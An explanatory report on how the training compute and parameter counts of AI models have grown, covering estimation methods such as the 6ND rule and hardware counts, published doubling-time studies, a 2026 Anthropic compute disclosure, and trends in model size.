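# The growth of training compute and model size in AI, and what it implies for capabilities and risk

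## What training compute, model size and doubling time mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Model size is the number of adjustable values in the model. Developers have greatly increased both since the early 2010s. The training compute of frontier language models (here, the most compute-intensive ones) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Forecasters and lawmakers watch compute because outsiders can often estimate it from a few published facts, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

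### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Parameters are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts, and most of them sit in big tables, or matrices, stacked in layers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide. A standard approximation for this design, 12 × layers × width squared, gives about 174 billion parameters, close to the usual round figure of 175 billion.

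Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Developers split text differently, so the ratio varies between companies.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes little space to store.

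A second stage uses reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, receives a reward for good answers and actions, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute when legislators were drafting the European Union's AI Act. Since then, developers have come to rely heavily on RL for reasoning and on synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models. Both can use significant compute that official counts often miss.

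### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are similar.

We can derive the number of FLOP in a pretraining run from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D.

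1. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so this "forward pass" costs about 2N FLOP per token.
2. To learn from the prediction, the software runs a "backward pass". It works out how the error would change if each parameter changed, and also how it would change with each layer's inputs, which it needs in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each of these two jobs costs about as much as the forward pass, so together they add 4N.
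3. The total is 6N per token. Over the whole run, training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this comes to 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues use the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and report 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

The rule omits some computation, including attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues give the extra FLOP per token in the forward pass as 2 × layers × context length × width, where context length is the number of tokens the model handles at once. With GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 5 billion FLOP per token to the main term's 350 billion, which is small enough to ignore. With a context 64 times longer, about 131,000 tokens, it would add nearly as much as the main term,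 which is too much to ignore. The rule also omits recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later, which adds another forward pass, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains. The chips then perform about 8N operations per token, although the conventional count stays at 6N.

A larger correction applies to models that use only some of their parameters for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Inactive parameters take up memory but add no arithmetic, so N in the formula must be the number of active parameters. For example, a hypothetical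 model with 1 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using the total count would overstate this twentyfold. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, therefore counts only the active experts.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the number of training tokens, so model size alone is a poor guide to it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that the compute used to train Gopher, a large model of the time, could train a model a quarter of the size on four times as many tokens, and that the smaller model performed better. Developers now often train small models on even more tokens relative to their size, because the resulting models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. That text still uses the 6ND rule,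 which Kaplan and colleagues set out six years earlier.

Many companies no longer publish N or D, so estimators calculate training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100 chip-days. Using a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, Epoch AI gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. On the same assumptions, GPT-3 would have needed about 97,000 chip-days, or a little over three months on a thousand chips.

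Such estimates can be far off. Epoch AI is 90% confident that its firmest estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, its middle group within a factor of 10, and its most speculative, including the one for GPT-4, within a factor of 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 equals about two years of growth. Errors that large could reverse the ranking of two particular models, though a trend across many models and years can still hold.

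### Training, research and running models

The 6ND rule estimates the compute for one pretraining run. An AI company also uses compute for research, including trial runs, failed ideas and models it never releases. It also uses compute to run finished models for users, which is called inference.

At three AI companies, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The pattern holds across very different budgets, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over roughly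 comparable periods. Three companies are still a small sample. The percentages are also shares of money, not FLOP. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably somewhat higher.

Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token, so a model has used as much compute in service as in pretraining once it has processed three times its training tokens. For GPT-3, that is 900 billion tokens, and a popular model can easily process more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they used only about a twentieth of the company's total compute. Outsiders have to estimate such figures because few companies disclose them. Anthropic's *Measurements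 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measurements that the company now shares publicly.

The RL stage of training includes a lot of inference. The model must generate its attempts, at 2N FLOP per token, before they can be rewarded, and it may learn nothing from many of them. Multiplying 6N by the number of tokens in a fixed dataset therefore does not measure the compute used in this stage.

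### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers report the growth of compute either as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time, and one converts into the other. Suppose a quantity grows g times a year. After T years it has grown by a factor of g^T. Setting g^T equal to 2 and solving for T gives ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm, so

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

On Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, which gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, so its doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies a quantity by about 3,100 and the slower one by about 98.

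Charts of training compute nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies compute by the same number, usually 10. If a model trained this year uses 10^23 FLOP and training compute grows fivefold each year, models in the next three years will use 5 × 10^23, 2.5 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. On an ordinary axis, each rise is five times the one before, so the curve quickly gets steeper. The base-10 logarithms are about 23, 23.7, 24.4 and 25.1, which rise by the same 0.7 each year. More generally, if compute starts at C₀ and is multiplied by g each year, then after t years C = C₀ × g^t and log C = log C₀ + t × log g, which is a straight line with slope log g. A straight line on such a chart therefore means constant percentage growth, and a line that flattens means percentage growth is slowing, even if the yearly increase in FLOP is still getting larger.

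The slope is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted straight lines of this kind to the logarithms of training compute and reported both slopes and doubling times. Rounding can make the two seem to disagree. For the decades before 2010, the paper gives a slope of 0.2 and a doubling time of 21.3 months. A slope of exactly 0.2 would mean a doubling time of 18 months; the unrounded slope is nearer 0.17.

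The logarithm also turns the product in the 6ND rule into a sum, so the slope for compute on the chart is the slope for parameters plus the slope for tokens. If developers double both parameters and tokens every year, compute quadruples every year. Compute can also keep rising steeply while model size barely changes, if the number of tokens grows fast enough.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly, on average, a pretrained model predicts text that it did not see in training. It describes one result of training, whereas parameters, tokens and FLOP describe the inputs. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. One that always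 gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would score 10.8. Some authors report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the last two models would have perplexities of 2 and 50,257. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text the model was tested on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes OpenAI's published series, which scores 13 models on one fixed dataset from the company's own codebase. Those losses can be compared with each other, but not with those of a company that tests on different text. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100, but one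 divides it into 50 tokens and the other into 100, their losses per token are 2 and 1. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the reinforcement learning (RL) stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes this gap largely to RL.

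How fast have compute and model size grown, and how certain are the figures? How much has that growth reduced loss and increased capability, and how much of the improvement came from better methods instead? The answers matter for judging what more compute implies for the risks of AI, and whether its growth resembles that of greenhouse gas emissions closely enough for one to serve as a guide to the other.

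## How fast training compute has grown

Since about 2010, the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. Before then it doubled roughly every 20 months. Researchers calculate these rates by compiling databases of well-known models, estimating the training compute of each one, and fitting a straight line to the logarithms. Published doubling times for the years after 2010 range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mainly because researchers picked different models and different years. In December 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, complicated these estimates by disclosing that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind its recent models.

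### Estimating the compute of a single run

Developers sometimes publish the training compute of a model. When they don't, researchers estimate it either by counting the operations or from the hardware used. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, contains worked examples of both methods.

To count operations, a researcher needs to know how much arithmetic one forward pass takes, how many training examples there were, and how many times training went through them. ResNet, an image classifier, needs 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps for a forward pass on one image. The developers used 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 128 times. The total is therefore

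C ≈ (11.4 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP

The 2 × 3 here is the factor of 6 in the 6ND rule, which uses the number of active parameters in place of the number of steps. An image network like ResNet applies the same parameter to many parts of an image, so the number of steps has to be calculated from the network's design.

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a simple case for the hardware method, because its developers reported training it for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips. Each chip had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, and OpenAI assumed that training achieved 33% of it. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

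C ≈ 2 × (1.58 × 10^12) × (5.5 × 86,400) × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The 33% is a guess based on experience, and the estimate is proportional to it. If the chips had achieved half of their peak speed, the estimate would be 50% higher.

OpenAI applied both methods to the same system whenever it could. For AlexNet, the results differ by about 7%. The widest gap among its published examples is for a 2016 project that searched automatically for good network designs, where counting gives 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gives 31. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) In most cases, Amodei and Hernandez also checked with the researchers who had built the system. They aimed to be within a factor of 2 to 3 of the truth, which is a small error compared with 300,000-fold growth.

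Such checks need information that many developers no longer release. Some entries in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models, rest on partial information about hardware, on benchmark scores or on leaks. Sometimes the developer has said only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. "Months" could mean two or six, a threefold difference in the estimate.

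### The 3.4-month doubling time

Amodei and Hernandez based their trend on 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, in 2017. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5 times a year. This is consistent with the 300,000-fold rise, which is about 18 doublings and would take a little over five years at that pace. OpenAI did not give an uncertainty interval for the doubling time.

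The trend depends heavily on the selection rule, which picks out the systems trained with the most compute. In the same year as AlphaGo Zero, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI put the compute for that work at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero took roughly 20,000 times as much. OpenAI left the transformer out of the trend and listed it separately, among important results that needed only modest compute.

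A 2019 addendum used ten older systems to extend the data back to 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. The older figures are rougher, intended only to be the right order of magnitude.

Training compute for the largest models soon stopped doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues recount a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, compute would have grown about 450-fold in the two and a half years between them. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. That estimate is now also out of date. Both analyses used a small sample, and AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute, was at the end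 of one period and near the start of the other.

### Three eras, 1952 to 2022

Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 models published between 1952 and early 2022. Each model had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a prominent product. Citations take years to build up, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for models from 2020 onward. They left out a few models with unusually low compute for their time, and counted only the compute used in each model's final training run.

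The 95% intervals for the trend lines come from repeating each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two. The intervals therefore account for both sampling variation and moderate errors in the estimates.

The results fall into three groups:

- From 1952 to 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (interval 17.0 to 29.3), based on only 19 models. That is about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.
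- From 2010 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) among 72 "regular-scale" models.
- From September 2015 to 2022, compute doubled every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) among 16 "large-scale" models. These began with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, and used about a hundred times as much compute as other models of their time, or more.

The biggest models grew more slowly than the rest, but from a much higher starting point. The researchers suggest that large companies had begun to spend far more on single projects than the earlier trend implied. They cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, though the companies that built them have not confirmed these figures.

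The change of pace around 2010 is the best supported of these findings. The intervals before and after it are far apart, and OpenAI's addendum, which uses different models, puts a similar break at about 2012. The slower large-scale trend is much less certain. Its interval overlaps with the one for regular-scale models, so the difference could be noise, as the researchers acknowledge. They also picked the large-scale models by looking at the chart, and only then looked for a numerical threshold that would reproduce their choice.

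### Growth since 2020

Two years later, with a much larger database, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) found in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* that growth between 2010 and May 2024 was similar for all notable models, recent large language models and the models of leading companies. For frontier models, which they defined as those in the top 10 by training compute at release, compute grew 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. They also tested whether a sudden acceleration, a break in the trend or a growth rate that keeps rising fit the data better than a plain exponential. None reliably did, although the data could not rule out an acceleration.

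Epoch AI's dashboard lists a current growth estimate of five times a year for training compute, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. This estimate covers only language models. Since 2020, the trend among the top five has risen about 10,000-fold. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the low end of the interval and about 7,800-fold at the high end.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which came out a little over five years earlier. That works out to growth of 4.2 times a year. The rate is below fivefold partly because GPT-3 was well above the trend when it appeared, and a rate calculated from only two models depends on which two are chosen.

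Very large training runs have also become more common. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above that level. Developers announced about two a month during 2024.

The table compares the main estimates. Where a study gives only a yearly multiple or only a doubling time, the other is calculated from it.

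| Study | Models and period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year | Interval for doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 compute-heavy systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5× | none given |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 | 1.5× | 17.0–29.3 (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3× | 4.3–9.0 (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3× | 7.7–17.1 (95%) |
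| Sevilla and Roldán | Top 10 by compute at release, 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 | 5.3× | 4.8–5.2 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–2025 | 5.6 | 4.4× | none given |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 | 5× | 4.6–6.0 (90%) |

These studies are not independent. Epoch AI's database grew out of the one that Sevilla and colleagues built in 2022, so the later rows partly reuse the same estimates. Their agreement shows that the trend continued as new models came out and that it doesn't depend on one particular fit, but it doesn't rule out an error in the shared data.

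### Why the doubling times differ

The choice of years accounts for much of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to roughly OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2) from 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI had used. This is close to OpenAI's result, which suggests that its estimate was reasonable for those years and that the error came from extrapolating the trend to later years.

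Their results show faster growth in each half of the decade than in the decade as a whole. The doubling time was 4.5 months from December 2017 to February 2022, compared with 5.7 months for the whole decade. This is possible because the two halves' trend lines don't meet. The line for the earlier years ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. The later period has 62 models in about four years, twice as many as the earlier one, and probably a larger share of models trained with modest compute. If a database covers recent work more thoroughly than old work, its trend line can drop in this way even if no developer reduces its compute.

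The starting year matters much less if the period is long. Many people date the rise of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were already training deep networks on graphics chips by then. The doubling time for training compute is 5.6 months if the period starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012.

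Single outliers can distort the estimate more, especially in a trend of record-setters, where a model counts only if it used more compute than every model before it. AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, used so much compute that few later models set a record. With both included, the sample for 2016 to 2022 has seven models and a doubling time of 8.5 months, with an interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Without them, more of the later models qualify, so the sample grows to nine, and the doubling time falls to 7.5 months. The researchers advise against relying on fits to record-setters for this reason.

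Where to draw the line between regular-scale and large-scale models is also a choice. Sevilla and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the logarithm of each model's compute lay above the average for models of about the same date. They set the threshold for large-scale models at 0.76, then tried two lower values, which moved more models into that group. The table gives the results for 2016 to 2022, with 95% intervals in brackets.

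| Threshold (standard deviations above average) | Large-scale models | Doubling time (months) | Regular-scale models | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6–21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6–8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8–19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6–8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3–22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9–9.9) |

Lowering the threshold moves 12 models from one group to the other and slows large-scale growth from about 2.2 times a year to 2.0, a small change compared with the width of the intervals. Splitting the models at all has a much bigger effect. With the split, the compute used for large-scale models doubles every 10.3 months, which multiplies it by about 57 over five years. Without the split, the doubling time is 6.0 months, which multiplies compute by about 1,000. In 2022, the data gave forecasters little basis for choosing between these rates for the largest models. Compute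 for the top language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much closer to the faster rate, so the 10-month trend turned out to be a poor guide.

More recent results depend less on such choices. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in growth rate when it tracked the top 5, 10 or 15 models, and very similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019.

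Growth also varies by type of model. In the 2022 data, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models, though the intervals overlap. The central estimate for game-playing systems was 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that it included falling compute. Compute for language models was already growing about 5.7-fold a year between 2009 and 2022, so the fivefold growth for frontier language models shows no sign of a speed-up. Comparing that fivefold growth with the 4.4-fold growth for all notable models could wrongly suggest one, because the 4.4-fold figure includes other types of model.

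Finally, a database can contain only the runs that its makers know about. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed secret runs among the possible reasons for the slower large-scale trend. Leaving out very large models that companies trained but kept secret would make measured growth too slow. Models that companies released without saying how they trained them can instead make measured growth too fast.

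### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the same figure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on social media that many of the models had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

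McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. If it had covered only pretraining, a low total might simply have meant that Anthropic had moved its compute to reinforcement learning.

Still, the statement gives only a ceiling, with no figures for individual models. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic releases small, cheap models as well as large ones. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the two largest families, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. It also doesn't cover models that Anthropic has trained but not released.

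Nesov's estimates for the Claude Opus 4 models show how a careful outsider can go wrong. He first put their initial training at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the hardware method with about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He assumed that Anthropic used an 8-bit number format, in which these chips do about twice as many operations per second as in the more precise 16-bit format. He now guesses that the company used 16-bit numbers and half as much chip time. Each change halves the estimate, so together they bring it to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under Anthropic's ceiling. Both of his original assumptions were reasonable, and Anthropic had published nothing that could have corrected them.

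Errors in individual estimates have little effect on a long trend if the estimates are too low about as often as they are too high. But if the newest estimates are mostly too high, the trend overstates growth. Suppose that compute appears to have grown fivefold a year for six years, or about 15,600-fold in total, but the estimates for the newest models are three times too high. The real increase would be about 5,200-fold, or 4.2 times a year, and the doubling time would be 5.8 months instead of 5.2. If the newest estimates were ten times too high, growth would be 3.4 times a year and the doubling time 6.8 months.

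The correction to Epoch AI's figure is probably at the small end of this range. Anthropic spoke only about its own models, while the trend tracks the most compute-intensive models from any developer. If the estimate for a Claude model falls far enough, another company's model replaces it in the top five. The growth rate would fall substantially only if estimates for several companies' models were similarly wrong, which is possible because outsiders use the same methods and kinds of assumptions for all of them.

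It is also unclear whether the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would have appeared by July 2026, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest run it knew of. Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, with others now catching up, developers may have trained larger models without revealing enough for an estimate, or growth may have slowed. The public data aren't yet enough to tell which explanation is right, so the fivefold rate is better supported for 2020 to 2025 than for 2026.

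The estimates for older models such as AlexNet, ResNet and GPT-3 are more reliable. They rest on details that the developers published, and the disclosure does not affect them. The finding that compute grew four- to fivefold a year through the 2010s and early 2020s therefore still holds. Even a Claude model at the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have used about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is growth of about 2.4 times a year over six and a half years.

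That lower rate and the fivefold trend measure different things. Epoch AI follows the models that used the most compute, which for years were usually also among the most capable. In 2026 the two groups overlapped less, and some of that year's most capable models used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, released the year before. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier of capability without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

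Anthropic's total use of compute has not slowed. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. These figures are in dollars and include the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run. They fit Kaplan's remark that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

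Anthropic's next large run may show whether the fivefold trend still holds. The company has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Before the disclosure, Nesov expected a 2027 frontier model to use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, close to what fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give. He now guesses 1.5 × 10^27, partly because he is counting 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations. If he is right, the run will use about three times as much compute as Grok 4 did, at least a year and a half later, so compute will have grown about twofold a year.

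## How fast parameter counts have grown

Parameter counts have grown much less steadily than training compute, because developers can spend extra compute on more training text instead of a bigger model. The largest language models grew more than a thousandfold between 2018 and 2020, but the leading ones probably shrank in 2023 and 2024. Published sizes have since climbed again, mostly because developers now build models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token.

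Estimates of the long-run growth rate differ. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's database, finds that parameter counts have roughly doubled every year since 2010. Another estimate is that they grow 2.8 times a year, or double every 8.1 months. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies model size by about 1,000 and the second by about 30,000.

The slower rate fits better with the other trends. Our World in Data also estimates that training datasets have doubled every nine to ten months, or grown about 2.4-fold a year. By the 6ND rule, twofold growth in parameters and 2.4-fold growth in data would make compute grow 4.8-fold a year, close to the 4.4-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for notable models. With 2.8-fold growth in parameters, compute would grow 6.7-fold a year. This is only a rough check, since the three trends don't cover exactly the same models.

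### The surge after 2018 and the parameter gap

Parameter counts began growing much faster around 2018, so no single growth rate describes the whole period. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, fitted trends to 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. Until 2018, model size doubled about every 39 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year. From 2018 to 2022, it doubled every 4.2 months, or grew about sevenfold a year. Individual models varied widely around the later trend, with release date explaining only 31% of the variation in their size.

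The surge came years after training compute began growing faster. The researchers suggest that language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use, were becoming more prominent at the time. Vision models grew more slowly. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later.

After GPT-3, developers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. Among the 102 models below this "parameter gap", size doubled every 8 months (interval 7.0 to 9.8), a 2.8-fold increase per year, while the 27 models above it show no growth. Much of the apparent 4.2-month doubling therefore came from the sudden arrival of a group of very large models.

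Villalobos and colleagues tested whether the gap could be due to chance by simulating 10,000 datasets in which model size followed one exponential trend with random scatter. They estimated the chance of a gap this wide at about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone the chance was 2%, which is the more relevant figure because the gap is mainly in language models. The selection rules may also have widened the gap, because the dataset includes only the largest model from each paper and leaves out mid-sized versions such as a 62-billion-parameter model in Google's PaLM family.

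Memory limits are one possible explanation. Training needs extra memory for every parameter, so a single chip of the time could train a model of only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a server with 8 or 16 chips could manage about 20 billion. Larger models had to be split across servers, which meant slower connections and a lot of new engineering. Since any model above 20 billion parameters required this engineering, it made sense for developers who did it to build a much bigger one. However, the practitioners the researchers asked did not describe this as a major factor in their decisions.

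The researchers found more support for an explanation based on competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating English text had to build something about as large or find a better method. Developers with other goals, such as generating Arabic or Japanese text, could still build smaller models. However, Word2vec, an earlier language system, was also about ten times larger than its predecessors, and no gap followed, which weakens this explanation.

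### Smaller models in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, released in March 2023. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from rumours. If it is right, the company's largest model grew about tenfold in the two years and nine months after GPT-3, or 2.3 times a year. Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, the growth was nearly 40 times a year.

Then the trend reversed. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by then.

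Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price, since a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled the cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on rented chips and found that a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size would match GPT-4o's speed and price. He warns that the result could easily be off by a factor of 2. The estimate for Claude is even weaker because it depends on a guess about Anthropic's profit margin.

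Models with published sizes support the general finding. Meta's Llama 3.3 had 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion, yet both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

Models shrank partly because researchers found in 2022 that developers had been making them too large for the amount of text they trained on. The sharp rise in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 also made models that are cheap to run more attractive. Meta, for example, trained a 70-billion-parameter model for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but used more compute for the Llama 3 version.

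Erdil gives further reasons. Developers had learned to train small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, which makes fast generation more valuable. Developers were also using compute to generate synthetic training data, which does not add parameters.

He did not expect the shrinkage to last, since the correction of 2022 could happen only once. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of leading models would be larger than GPT-4. The leading companies keep model sizes secret, so outsiders still can't be certain whether he was right.

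### Total and active parameters

Among models with published sizes, parameter counts are clearly growing again, through the mixture-of-experts design. This design uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, so a model can grow without a proportional increase in the compute needed to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters but uses only 104 billion for any one token.

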